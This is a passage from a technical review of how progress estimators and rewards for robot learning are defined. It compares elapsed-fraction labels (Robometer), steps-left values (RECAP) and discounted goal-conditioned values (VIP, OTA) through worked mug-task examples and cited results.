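A failed attempt has no sensible t/T. If the arm drops the mug at step 30 of 40 and the recording continues, the last frame would be falsely labeled 1, and a person would have to choose any other label. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, designed their estimator to address this problem because robots in training produce many failures.

Robometer adds three outputs to the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-4B. The first predicts progress as a probability distribution over 10 bins spanning 0 to 1, and the progress score is the probability-weighted average of the bins. For successful demonstrations, the training label is the elapsed fraction t/T, shared between the two nearest bins. The second output estimates whether the task is complete at a given frame, and the third predicts which of two videos shows the task done better.

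Failed runs enter the training through this third output, because a program can pair a failure with a success at the same task without knowing how much progress the failure made. Other pairs match a video of the requested task with a video of a different task, or a normal video with a rewound copy. Every video has eight frames when it reaches the model, whatever its original length, so the model can't use length to judge quality.

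The dataset, RBM-1M, holds just over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot and from people. Even its successful demonstrations needed some correction by hand, because operators often keep recording after the task is done. Liang and colleagues watched ten recordings from each source, marked where the task ended and set a cutoff, after which every frame counts as 1. This took about two minutes per source. In one source the cutoff fell at 70% of the recording. Where the endings varied too much for a single cutoff, they did not use t/T and kept the videos only for comparisons.

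In the main policy experiment, a robot arm practised for up to 45 minutes at putting a bowl on a table. Its success rate rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward, which grades attempts from 1 to 5. On a longer task, putting corn in a pot and then the lid on, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and did not improve with RoboReward. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

The progress score can't explain all of this, because in both experiments the estimator was also used to detect success, and the logs show 45 false successes for RoboReward and none for Robometer. A simulated test with five runs on each of two tasks better isolates the effect of the training method. The policy learned faster with the full Robometer than with versions trained without failed runs, and it needed two to four times less practice than with the success reward alone.

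### An average over demonstrations

Suppose two people demonstrate the mug task and both grip the mug at step 20. One finishes at step 40 and the other at step 100. The moment "mug gripped" gets a label of 0.5 in the first recording and 0.2 in the second. If the two videos look alike up to that point, the network has to give them the same score x, and the squared error

(x − 0.5)² + (x − 0.2)²

is smallest at x = 0.35. Robometer's bins lead to the same number. The model learns to put half the probability near 0.5 and half near 0.2, and the average is again 0.35. Its probabilities would reveal the disagreement, but the reward uses only the average.

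Counting frames would not help here, because both people gripped the mug at the same step. The labels differ because of what happened afterwards. T is the steps taken so far plus the steps still to come, so a demonstrator who dawdles at the cupboard door lowers the label of a perfectly good grip 60 steps earlier. In general, the learned score of a state is the average of t/T over all the demonstration frames that look like it, so a person who lingers there counts for more. (The developers of SARM, a stage-based estimator, report this kind of label noise for a flattened shirt.)

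If a robot's reward is the change in score, the reward for each phase of the task is proportional to the time demonstrators spent on it. In a 40-second recording with 16 seconds of lining up the grip and 6 seconds of carrying, the first phase gives a reward of 0.4 and the second 0.15. Time spent is often a reasonable guide to difficulty, since people slow down for delicate work, but they also slow down when the remote control is awkward, and the label does not distinguish these causes.

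The label keeps rising when the demonstrator pauses, by 0.1 if the pause takes 4 of the 40 seconds. An estimator that sees one image at a time can't learn this, because the image stays the same. One that sees recent frames can learn to raise its score when nothing moves, and a robot could then earn reward by freezing. Robometer's cutoffs deal with the most common pause, the one at the end, and Robometer also deletes the steps without movement from one set of simulated demonstrations. Rewinding may help too, because a still stretch looks the same in both directions, so its rising and falling labels partly cancel.

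States that no demonstrator visited have no label. The estimator scores them by their resemblance to its training states, so it can score a good but unusual method too low and a failure that ends in a familiar pose too high.

### Speed and the two routes

Whether this definition rewards speed depends on how the engineer uses the score. Of the two routes to the shelf, route A is quick (10 steps, 90% success), and route B includes a stop for a better grip (20 steps, 99% success). Suppose all the demonstrators took route A. Along route A, the score rises evenly from 0.6 to 1. On route B, it first drops from 0.6 to 0.4 as the arm puts the mug down, then climbs back to 0.6 as the arm picks it up. If the mug falls, the score is 0 from then on, except in the last row.

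| Reward | Route A (quick) | Route B (careful) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score, no discount | 8.1 | 13.2 |
| Raw score plus 200 for success, γ = 0.99 (ReWiND in simulation) | 172.2 | 175.4 |
| Raw score minus 1 per step, no discount (after Robometer) | −14.0 | −7.0 |
| Change in score, no discount | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Change in score, γ = 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Change in score, γ = 0.99, fallen mug scores 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

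The raw score favours route B mainly because reward accumulates with time spent, and the ten extra steps add about 5. In ReWiND's version, the discounted bonus alone slightly favours route A, but the reward from the extra steps outweighs that difference. Any incentive to finish quickly in ReWiND therefore comes from the discount on the bonus, while the progress score favours taking longer.

Liang and colleagues added an open charge for time. In the bowl experiment, the robot lost 1 at every step until success and received the score on top, so a step at a score of 0.5 cost it 0.5. That makes hovering unprofitable. It also makes route B's detour cost 5, yet route B still comes out ahead in the table, because only a detected success or the limit of 240 steps ends an attempt. If the choice between routes comes at step 100, a robot that drops the mug on route A goes on losing 1 per step for another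 130 steps. If a fall ended the attempt at once, route A would win by −1.0 to −5.8. (The experiment also used a slight discount, which doesn't change the order.)

Rewarding the change in score comes closest to ignoring speed. Without discounting, only the first and last scores matter, so route B wins by the amount the estimator deducts for a fall. With γ at 0.99, later gains count for less, which favors the quick route, and route B wins only if the estimator scores a fallen mug at least 0.56 below a finished task. Neither ReWiND nor Robometer uses this reward, but other systems do. For them, the objection that the reward favors speed becomes partly a question of whether the estimator detects failures.

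Du, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) do penalize slowness in *To Err is Robotic*. They trained an estimator to predict how long the demonstrators would need to finish from each state, and they interrupt the robot when it falls behind that pace. If ten steps bring the goal only five steps nearer, the robot backs off and tries something else. Under t/T with undiscounted changes in score, those ten steps would earn the same total reward as the demonstrators' five.

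This criticism is strongest when the score decides which recordings a policy should imitate. Suppose an engineer weights each ten-step stretch by its rise in score. If one person carries the mug to the shelf in 10 steps and another takes the same path in 20, the first gets a weight of 0.4 for the stretch and the second gets 0.2 for each half, so the policy copies the faster person more. On route B, the ten steps of setting the mug down and picking it up again end at the same score they started from. They get a weight of zero, so the policy never learns the better grip.

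Robometer's method of choosing data avoids the first problem. It cuts recordings into segments and ranks each one as a whole, either by comparing it with other segments or by how closely its score follows time. A slow segment with a steadily rising score ranks as high as a fast one. But it cuts the recordings where the gripper opens or closes or the arm changes pace, so the part of route B where the arm sets the mug down would probably become a segment with a falling score and rank near the bottom under the time-based method. Robometer chose 100 segments per task out of 615 from unlabelled recordings. Liang and colleagues found that policies trained on the segments it chose by comparison succeeded in 65% and 70% of trials on two tasks, and that no other method got above 15%.

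### Rewinding, comparisons and more data

Defenders of the elapsed fraction can answer that nobody trains on it alone any more. Tests that remove one part of Robometer's training at a time show how much the other parts contribute. The tests use videos from scenes outside the training data. The gap in the last column is the average difference between the final scores of successful and failed attempts at the same task.

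| Training | Correlation with time | Ranking of attempts by quality | Gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| t/T labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| t/T and comparisons, no failed runs | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Full training | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Full training without rewinding | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.15 |

With t/T labels alone, the model's scores follow time almost perfectly, and failures end with nearly the same score as successes. This strongly supports the complaint that the label rewards looking like a demonstration. The repairs make the gap between successes and failures four times as large, which is good evidence for them, but the resulting 0.32 is still well short of the 0.56 that route B needs under discounted changes in score. The last row of the earlier table uses this 0.32 gap. Dropping a mug is a more visible failure than most, so the real gap in that case could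 be wider.

Rewinding makes a robot that has to step back in order to do better look like one that is failing. A reversed video of an arm picking up a mug shows the arm putting it down, which is how route B begins, so the training teaches the estimator that this move loses progress. Usually it does, and ReWiND's score for ranking attempts fell from 0.82 to 0.56 when Zhang and colleagues left rewinding out. Robometer's failure alarm, which goes off when the score falls over a short window, caught 77% of failed attempts on average and wrongly flagged 30% of successful ones.

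Robometer's comparisons pair success with failure, the right task with the wrong one, and forward video with rewound video. Unless two successes have different grades, these pairs don't rank a quick success against a careful one either, so at least Robometer doesn't learn a preference for speed from them.

Both papers report success rates rather than completion times, so their results don't show whether the trained robots hurried. Liang and colleagues came closest to testing unusual routes when they scored the same coffee-making video with two different instructions. The score stalled and sometimes fell with a short instruction, but kept rising with a detailed one. That suggests an engineer could protect route B by writing the second grip into the instruction, though this is one task and nobody trained a policy on it.

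More varied data should help by covering more ways of doing a task. Robometer's dataset includes recordings of policies that use different strategies, but one such source, AutoEval, is used only for the comparisons because its automatic success labels are unreliable. More varied data also includes more demonstrators working at different paces, which leads to more averaging across those paces.

In ReWiND's tests, the score for ranking attempts fell only from 0.82 to 0.76 without the Open-X recordings, but it fell to 0.18 with all of Open-X and none of the hundred local demonstrations. Liang and colleagues, whose team overlaps with ReWiND's, trained a scaled-up version of ReWiND's network on their own data, with comparisons added. It ranked attempts in unfamiliar scenes no better than chance (0.01), though the same training worked on a large pretrained vision-language model.

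## Steps left until success: RECAP

The elapsed fraction depends on the time a demonstrator has already spent, whereas temporal distance counts only the steps left. Someone who fumbles with the cupboard door for a minute before gripping the mug then has as many steps left as someone who opened it easily, if both carry the mug at the same pace. Temporal distance also works better for failed attempts, because a designer only has to choose how many steps from success a dropped mug should count as.

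The robotics company Physical Intelligence built a training method called RECAP ("RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies", where RL is reinforcement learning) on this label. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and the model it produced, also called π∗0.6. The model is a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs the movements of a robot's arms.

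### A cost of 1 per step

A person judges each attempt a success or a failure once it is over. That one judgement fixes the reward at every step t of an attempt that ends at step T:

| Step | Reward |
|---|---|
| Last step (t = T), success | 0 |
| Last step (t = T), failure | −C_fail |
| Every other step | −1 |

RECAP uses no discount factor, so the return from step t of a successful attempt is −(T − t), the negative of the number of steps left. In a failed attempt, it is −(T − t) − C_fail. Amin and colleagues describe C_fail only as a constant large enough to give failed attempts low values.

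Because tasks differ in length, RECAP rescales these returns to between −1 and 0, based on the longest attempt at each task. If the longest attempt took 200 seconds, a half-folded shirt that needs another 50 seconds has a value of −0.25, or a progress score of 0.75 after adding 1. A C_fail as large as the longest attempt would push the returns of failed attempts below −1. If the program cuts these returns off at −1, a failure counts the same as a success that is still 200 seconds away, so the penalty for failing depends on the length of the longest attempt rather than on C_fail.

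The progress estimator, which Amin and colleagues call a value function, has the same design as the policy but uses a smaller pretrained model. Like Robometer, it assigns probabilities to bins, here 201 between −1 and 0, and averages over them to get one value. Training raises the probability of the bin containing the attempt's eventual return. Suppose nine out of ten attempts that pass through a state succeed 10 seconds later, and the tenth fails immediately. The network should put 90% of its probability near −0.05 and 10% near −1. The average is −0.145, the same as for a state 29 seconds away from certain success, so the average alone can't distinguish a risk of failure from a longer time to success.

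Amin and colleagues first train the value function and the policy on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. They then specialize the policy for one task at a time, starting with demonstrations of that task. In each later round, robots attempt the task on their own, in some cases with an operator ready to take over when something goes wrong. The team adds all the attempts, both successes and failures, to the task's data, then retrains the value function and then the policy on the full set.

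### From steps left to a label on each action

RECAP never pays the robot the value as a reward while it works. The value function instead goes through the recordings and rates each action by its advantage, meaning how much better it turned out than expected. Let d be the predicted number of steps left. During specialization, the program compares each moment with the one 50 steps later, about a second of robot time:

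advantage = d(now) − d(50 steps later) − 50

An arm that gets 50 steps closer to the goal in 50 steps has an advantage of 0. If it gets 80 steps closer, the advantage is 30, and if it stands still, the advantage is −50. Pausing therefore lowers the advantage, even though it raises the elapsed fraction.

The program then compares the advantage with a threshold for the task and adds the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the policy's input. The policy learns to imitate every recorded action, good or bad, together with its label. When the robot goes to work, its input always contains the positive label, so it produces the kind of action that earned that label in training. Training leaves the label out 30% of the time, which gives engineers the option of strengthening the effect:

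new policy ∝ policy without label × (policy with positive label ÷ policy without label)^β

At β = 1 this is the policy with the positive label. Higher values favor actions that are much more common with the label than without it. When Amin and colleagues raise β above 1, they keep it between 1.5 and 2.5 because high values can make the robot move too aggressively.

RECAP gives two kinds of data the positive label without using the value function. Operators' corrections always get it, on the assumption that an expert's correction is good, and the task's demonstrations get it when they are used to train the first specialized policy.

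Because RECAP labels recorded actions, the robot can't learn to exploit the value function's mistakes, as it could under ReWiND. But a mistake can still give a good label to a bad action that a person or earlier policy took, and the next round of data will then contain more of it. The labels also discard the size of the advantage, so an action that saves one second can get the same label as one that prevents a fall. *ValueFormer* (2026) keeps the size. It also indexes its labels by task stage, because a count of remaining steps ties the label to time.

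### What the robots achieved

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on a two-armed robot. They measured success rate and throughput, the number of successes per hour.

| Task | Time limit | Attempts collected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | 300 autonomous in each of two rounds | Success above 90% after one round, throughput up 50% after two |
| Folding 11 kinds of laundry (tested on button-up shirts) | 500 s | 450 autonomous, 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
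| Making a double espresso | 200 s | 414 autonomous, 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved, success above 90% |
| Assembling, labelling and stacking a box | 600 s | 600 autonomous, 360 with corrections in each of two rounds | Throughput fell in the first round and doubled in the second |
| Folding one T-shirt, collar centred and facing up | 200 s | 600 in each of two rounds | 97% success |

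Most of these rows compare the final model with the same model after it had trained on demonstrations of the task but before it had practised. The final model also beat the pretrained π∗0.6 and its predecessor π0.6, which learned only by imitation. Physical Intelligence's post *π∗0.6* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the success rate for espresso also more than doubled. That is hard to reconcile with the paper, because if failures only halved and success ended above 90%, it must have started at around 80% or more.

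Practice gave the final model more data as well as better labels, so these gains don't isolate the effect of the value function. A test on T-shirts and shorts separates the effects of data and labels better, because Amin and colleagues gave the same data to PPO and to advantage-weighted regression, which imitates actions in proportion to how good they look instead of labelling them. Both had much lower throughput than RECAP, which is evidence that the labelling helps. Advantage-weighted regression produced a reasonably successful policy, but a much slower one. No experiment swapped the steps-left value for another definition of progress, so the results don't show whether counting steps works better than, for example, predicting the chance of success.

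Kripner and Straka (2026), in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, found no gain from a similar method. Their simulated arm moves a chess king between two named squares. They took a policy with a 32% success rate, recorded 1,000 of its attempts and added them to its 1,000 demonstrations. Over 1,000 test trials, the policy trained with value-function labels succeeded 30.0% of the time, compared with 29.9% for one trained on the demonstrations alone. Imitating the successful attempts gave 32.9%, a difference within the noise.

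On attempts not seen in training, the value function's error averaged about 7 seconds for successes and 25 seconds for failures. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because before the outcome is clear even a perfect value function must predict an average, and most of the training attempts succeeded. But 48% of the frames in failed attempts got the positive label, compared with 72% in successful ones, so the labels were of little use for finding what had gone wrong.

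The threshold may have contributed. Kripner and Straka set it at the 30th percentile of advantages, so about 70% of frames were above it. Amin and colleagues also mention a 30th percentile in their main text, but according to their appendix, about 30% of the data got the positive label in pretraining and about 40% in later rounds. The threshold can't fully explain the result, though, because Kripner and Straka also tried labelling every frame of a success positive and every frame of a failure negative, and that policy succeeded 29.8% of the time. They left out RECAP's pretraining with labels and its human corrections (a scripted stand-in for the corrections gave no consistent gain), so their result raises doubts only about the labelling step.

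### Whose steps

The number of steps left depends on the policy the agent follows. *Learning Temporal Distances* (2024) defines the hitting time, the number of steps until the agent first reaches the goal, for a particular policy. Once the arm has picked up the mug, for example, a demonstrator might need 16 more steps, the current policy 30 and the best possible policy 12.

Counting the demonstrators' steps gives the robot credit for reaching states that only a person could handle, such as a mug half over the edge of the shelf.

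The ideal potential would be based on the number of steps the best policy has left until success, but no recording shows that number. An estimator would have to infer it by combining the fastest parts of different attempts. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that such methods could do better, but they fit the recorded returns instead because they found that simple and reliable.

RECAP therefore estimates the steps left for whoever produced the data. In pretraining that is the demonstrators, and later it is a mixture of demonstrators and successive policies. If the pool holds 100 frames of the gripped mug from demonstrators with 16 steps left and 300 from the policy with 30 left, the estimate is 26.5 steps. Most of the demonstrators' actions then look better than average and most of the policy's look worse, which pushes the policy towards the faster group. In theory, a policy trained with accurate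 advantages is guaranteed to do at least as well as the mixture, but not to improve on the latest policy, which may already be better than the mixture.

### What a failed attempt costs

With a failure cost of C, the average returns of route A (10 steps, 90% success) and route B (20 steps, 99% success) are

A: −10 − 0.1C  B: −20 − 0.01C

(The last step costs 0 or C rather than 1, but this changes both totals equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison.) Route B is better only if 0.09C is more than 10, so C has to exceed about 111. In general, the careful route is better when C is greater than the number of extra steps divided by the reduction in the chance of failure.

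| Treatment of failures | Route A | Route B | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the data | −10 | −20 | A |
| C = 50 | −15 | −20.5 | A |
| C = 111 | −21.1 | −21.1 | about equal |
| C = 500 | −60 | −25 | B |

C also determines when an agent does better by giving up. An agent with n steps to go and a chance p of success has an expected loss of n + (1 − p)C if it continues and C if it fails at once. Continuing is better only if p is greater than n/C. With C at 111 and 30 steps to go, an agent with less than a 27% chance of success does better by dropping the mug immediately. With a large C, giving up is better only when success is very unlikely.

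*Learn the Task, Not the Schedule* (2026), a paper on two-armed robots, compares policies by counting each failure as twice the average time of that policy's successes. By this measure, route A takes 11 steps on average and route B takes 20.2. Because a policy's average can never exceed twice the average time of its successes, route A would still score better than route B if it succeeded only once in 100 attempts, with an average of 19.9 steps. The paper uses this measure to report results, not to train robots, but it shows how a reasonable-looking penalty can make reliability almost irrelevant.

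Another option is to give every frame of a failed attempt the same low label. *RePO-VLA* (2026) rejects this as too coarse, since many failures begin with a correct approach. RECAP mostly avoids the problem in its later rounds. A good grip keeps its high value if most attempts that pass through it succeed, and the value drops where the failed attempt departs from the others.

### Counting only the survivors

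A designer who has no failed attempts, or doesn't know how to label them, may fit the distance estimator to successes alone. The estimator then learns the average time of successful attempts and ignores the time spent on failed ones. On route A, every successful attempt takes 10 steps from the moment of choice, so the estimated distance is 10. It would still be 10 if the route succeeded half the time or once in 100 attempts, because the average excludes attempts that drop the mug. This survivorship error makes a risky state look close to the goal.

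Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *ChronoSRL*, identify this error in methods that learn distances from the time taken to reach a goal. These methods give two actions the same distance if both reach the goal in the same number of steps, even if one succeeds far more often. Their own system still learns such distances, but only to organize the network's internal representation. It trains the policy on other predictions, including the chance at each step that the agent still hasn't reached the goal. An attempt that doesn't reach the goal within a window of 1,000 steps counts as evidence that the time is at least 1,000. On its own, the part of their formula that uses this chance, with their discount factor of 0.999, gives about 72 discounted steps for route A and about 26 for route B, so the careful route is clearly better. Because failures are treated as very long waits, the length of the window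 sets the penalty for failure.

Leaving failures out of the training data also distorts estimates for states that no successful attempt visited. *WorldGuide* (2026) describes a related problem in a model that predicts the consequences of a robot's actions. When the model learns only from expert demonstrations, it represents failures as close to successes, and the estimated distance to success stays low even after the robot makes a mistake.

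RECAP's failure penalty protects against the survivorship error only when the value function has been trained on enough failures. The value function is pretrained on demonstrations, which are mostly successes, so the robot's own failed attempts matter a great deal in later rounds.

The labels can also reintroduce the error. Suppose half the recorded attempts take each route, and the program rates the choice of route by the outcome of the whole attempt. Quick successes make up 45% of attempts and have the best possible return, −10. If only the top 30% of returns get the positive label, all of them will be quick successes. Failures on route A fall below the threshold whether C is 10 or 10,000, so C has no effect. RECAP's pretraining uses advantages of this kind, with about 30% of the data labelled positive. Its later rounds compute advantages over only 50 steps, which usually end well before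 the outcome, so the value function's average over successes and failures determines the label, and C affects it again.

### Speed at a stated price

Under elapsed fraction, any preference for speed is a side effect of how the engineer uses the score. RECAP's reward makes that preference explicit by penalizing each step, and it penalizes a failure as much as C steps. In the conference version of the paper, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) write that the step penalty is meant for "encouraging the robot to perform the task as quickly as possible".

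That is a defect for someone with a single porcelain mug to put away, unless C is high enough to reflect the mug's value. But Physical Intelligence is aiming for throughput in places like a factory that packs chocolates. A robot that folds boxes twice as fast with the same success rate is better by that standard, and a reward that ignored speed would not capture the improvement.

A throughput target implies a value for C. A failure wastes time the robot could have spent producing a success, so its cost is the average time per success under the best policy. If attempts run back to back, route A produces a mug on the shelf every 11.1 steps, and with C at 11.1 it easily beats route B. If resetting the scene takes 90 steps after each attempt, both routes produce one success every 111 steps, which is the same break-even point as before. With longer resets, route B has the higher throughput, so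 even a user who cares only about output may prefer the careful route. Breakage raises the right C further.

Amin and colleagues don't give a value for the failure penalty, C_fail, so it's unclear how many extra steps count as much as a failure. The rescaling may also change the penalty's effect. Time limits further penalize slowness, since most failures in the box task happened because the robot ran out of time.

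Speed also depends on what counts as reaching the goal. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an agent trained to minimize the time until it first reaches a goal has no reason to slow down, steady itself or stay there. An arm could swing the mug onto the shelf and knock it off again. The paper therefore requires the agent to spend several consecutive steps at the goal. In RECAP, a person inspects the result, so a shirt counts only if the robot has folded and stacked it properly.

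Penalizing long attempts too early can slow learning. *Z-1* (2026) tests ways of rewarding faster successes on a pick-and-place task with GRPO, which compares attempts in groups. In the harsher version, a slow success got a negative signal whenever every attempt in its group had succeeded. This cut the number of steps substantially, but the success rate rose more slowly than with a gentler version that also shortened the attempts. In *Where Success Breaks* (2026), penalizing the length of successful attempts gave a success rate at least 6.7% lower than labeling the phase where an attempt failed, with attempts of about the same length. Both results suggest making the robot reliable before making it fast. Amin and colleagues did roughly this with T-shirts and shorts. Training on careful demonstrations had produced a slow policy that usually succeeded, so they raised the threshold until only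 about 10% of the data got the positive label.

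## Discounted value: VIP and goal-conditioned value functions

RECAP needs a separate constant to set the penalty for failure. A discounted value seems not to need one. It is 1 for an agent already at the goal and 0 for an agent that will never reach it. Values in between depend on how likely the agent is to get there and how soon.

### Chance and time in one number

Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *GTRL*, define the value of a state s for a goal g under a policy π as

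V^π(s, g) = E[γ^T]

where T is the number of steps until the agent first reaches the goal, and γ^T counts as 0 if it never does. In the mug task, route A takes 10 steps and succeeds 90% of the time, so at γ = 0.99 its value is 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰, or 0.814. Route B takes 20 steps and succeeds 99% of the time, which gives 0.810. (The return r₀ + γr₁ + … doesn't discount the first reward, so it makes both values larger by a factor of 1/γ and leaves their order alone.)

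If the environment is deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result, the best policy takes the shortest path of d steps. The formula then reduces to

V* = γ^d, so d = ln V* / ln γ

At γ = 0.99, a value of 0.818 means that the goal is 20 steps away. Many systems instead use a reward of −1 for every step before the goal and discount that. The best value is then −(1 − γ^d)/(1 − γ), and Opryshko, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, give the matching inverse:

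d = ln(1 + (1 − γ)V*) / ln γ

The two conventions rank policies identically even when outcomes are random, because the value under the second is −(1 − E[γ^T])/(1 − γ), which increases with E[γ^T]. Under the second convention, an agent that never reaches the goal gets −1/(1 − γ), which is −100 at γ = 0.99 and −20 at γ = 0.95, so the choice of γ also sets the penalty for failure.

The discount can also be read as a risk of interruption. Suppose a power cut ends the attempt with probability 1 − γ at every step. The chance that the power lasts for T steps is γ^T, so the value is the probability that the agent reaches the goal before the power fails. At γ = 0.99, the power lasts 100 steps on average. Without power cuts (γ = 1), the value is the probability of success. A designer can then ask whether the assumed risk is realistic. It may be for a robot that people often interrupt, but for an arm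 working alone in a quiet kitchen, the discount makes slow work look riskier than it is.

### The price of a step

| γ | Average steps before the power fails | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.539 | 0.355 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.814 | 0.810 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.891 | 0.970 |

The ranking of the two routes reverses at a γ of about 0.9905, so a designer who rounds γ to two decimal places may unknowingly change which one ranks higher. In general, n extra steps are worth taking only if they multiply the chance of success by more than γ^−n. At γ = 0.95, route B's ten extra steps would have to multiply it by more than 1.67, so even a firmer grip that raised success from 60% to 99% would not justify them.

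How much a delay lowers the value also depends on the length of a step, because γ applies once per step. These examples use one-second steps. If the arm took 50 steps per second and γ stayed at 0.99, route A would take 500 steps and route B 1,000, and route A's value would be more than 100 times as high. Keeping the original discount per second would require a γ of about 0.9998.

Raising γ doesn't fully protect the porcelain mug either. An arm that smashes the mug and one that never moves both have a value of 0, so the value reflects the failure to complete the task but not the damage to the mug.

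Discounted value and average steps can also rank two methods in opposite orders. Suppose one method takes either 10 or 90 steps with equal chance, another always takes 45, and both always succeed. The first averages 50 steps, so the second is better by temporal distance. At γ = 0.95, however, the first has a value of about 0.30 and the second about 0.10. Compared with finishing in 45 steps, finishing in 10 raises the value by 0.50, while finishing in 90 lowers it by only 0.09 because a 45-step success is already worth so little. The second method has the higher value only if γ is above about 0.994.

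For the same reason, the inverse formula converts the value of 0.30 into 23 steps, less than half the true average. When arrival times vary, the formula always gives fewer steps than the average, because discounting gives quick arrivals more weight than slow ones. A discounted value is therefore higher for unpredictable timing than for steady timing with the same average. That suits someone who may be interrupted, but it's a poor fit for a factory line that needs each part on schedule.

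### VIP: a value learned from people's videos

Value-Implicit Pre-training (VIP) learns a discounted value from video of people and uses it to reward robots. In *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) trained it on about 72,000 clips from Ego4D, a large collection of first-person recordings of everyday activities. The clips were 10 to 150 frames long, and none showed the robots or tasks used in the later tests.

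Videos don't record the actions that a policy would need to learn. Ma and colleagues therefore rewrote policy learning as its dual, an equivalent optimization problem whose unknown is the value function. If the environment is deterministic, actions drop out of the equations, and pairs of neighbouring frames are enough to learn the value function.

VIP's network turns an image into a list of 1,024 numbers. The value of an image for a goal image is minus the straight-line distance D between their two lists. In each training step, the program cuts a stretch out of a clip and treats its last frame as the goal. One part of the training objective pulls the first and last frames together. The other works on neighbouring frames and pushes them towards the relation

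D(frame) = 1 + γ · D(next frame)

with γ at 0.98. If D is 0 at the goal, this relation makes D the discounted number of frames left, (1 − γ^d)/(1 − γ). Nobody has to label anything, and the method doesn't assume that the whole clip shows a single task.

To use VIP on a robot, a person supplies an image of the finished task. The reward for each step is the decrease in D, which is a plain progress difference. Ma and colleagues split this reward into a distance penalty and a shaping term, and conclude that it preserves the optimal policy. That conclusion holds for the task of keeping D small, which may differ from the user's task because VIP adds no separate reward for success.

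Ma and colleagues tested VIP on 12 simulated kitchen tasks from three camera angles. A planner tried short action sequences in the simulator and favoured those that ended nearest the goal picture. With VIP, it solved about 30% of the tasks, and 44% when it could try more sequences. With other image networks, trying more sequences often made results worse because the planner found scenes that scored well without progress on the task. A policy that learned by trial and error succeeded 40% of the time with VIP's reward, but never succeeded with the same image network and a reward given only for success.

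The real-robot experiments used about 20 demonstrations per task (for the drawer, 10 demonstrations and 20 failures). The table compares plain imitation of these recordings with imitation that gives more weight to steps with a higher reward. R3M is an earlier image network trained on the same human videos as VIP.

| Task | Plain imitation, VIP images | Weighted by VIP reward | Weighted by R3M reward |
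|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 50% | 100% | 80% |
| Push a bottle | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| Put a toy melon on a plate | 10% | 60% | 0% |
| Fold a towel | 20% | 90% | 0% |

Each figure comes from only 10 trials, but the first two columns share the same images and data, so the comparison isolates the reward quite well. The reward was still noisy, and in the robot recordings the distance to the goal rose instead of falling on 24% of steps, compared with 32% for R3M.

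Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that VIP's distance is symmetric. A mug on the shelf is as far from its broken pieces as the pieces are from the mug on the shelf, although the arm can break the mug but can't reassemble it. VIP also needs a picture of the finished task, which can't specify intermediate steps. Later reward models such as ReWiND and Robometer take a written instruction instead and learn from the fraction of a recording that has elapsed. Discounted values are still common in offline goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from fixed recordings to reach whichever state a user requests. These methods can use the robot's recorded actions, and any later state in a recording can serve as a goal for the earlier ones.

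### Flat scores far from the goal

Discounting gives states far from the goal similar values. If VIP learned its relation exactly on a 150-frame clip, D would start at 47.6 and fall by 4.2 over the first 50 frames, by 11.6 over the next 50 and by 31.8 over the last 50. The final third of the clip would account for two thirds of the reward, whereas an elapsed-fraction score would spread the reward evenly across the clip. An untrained robot spends most of its time in the early part of the task, where VIP's signal is weakest.

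With a reward of −1 per step and γ at 0.99, a state 500 steps from the goal has a value of −99.34 and one 600 steps away has a value of −99.76, so a prediction error of 0.5 can reverse their order. Converting values to steps doesn't remove the error. If values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with 1 at the goal, an error of 0.001 shifts the estimated distance by about a tenth of a step when the goal is about 10 steps away (a value of 0.9), but by about 15 steps when it is 500 steps away.

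*Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports this reversal in HIQL, a trained system in which one policy proposes subgoals and another carries them out. The tests used simulated mazes with routes of 250 to 2,000 steps. The learned values were accurate near the goal. Far from the goal, states closer to it often had lower values than more distant ones, so the signal for choosing a subgoal had the wrong sign. HIQL succeeded less than 20% of the time on many of the mazes. When a program supplied perfect subgoals, the same low-level policy succeeded about 90% of the time.

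Their remedy, OTA, updates the value over jumps of n steps and applies γ once per jump. This puts distant goals fewer updates away, but it also weakens the discount on each step. With γ at 0.99 and jumps of 10 steps, the discount per step is the same as at a γ of about 0.999. In tests by Opryshko and colleagues on their largest humanoid maze, where the recordings are short and the agent has to join several together, OTA succeeded 81.6% of the time and HIQL 4.4%.

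Opryshko and colleagues use the trained value function without retraining it and rely on it only over short distances. Their method picks 4,000 recorded states, converts the values between them into step counts, and searches for the shortest route, with a heavy penalty on long hops. The policy then follows the route one nearby state at a time. This raised HIQL from 4.4% to 78.1% on the same maze. On four robot-arm tasks, the method added at most two percentage points to a different base policy. The recordings for those tasks contained few states between the start and the goal, so the method could not find a chain of short hops. This matters for progress estimators because they are usually used on arm tasks.

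A third approach changes how the value function learns. In *Transitive RL* (2025), Park, Oberai and colleagues use the fact that distances add and discounted values therefore multiply. For any state w along the way,

V*(s, g) ≥ V*(s, w) · V*(w, g)

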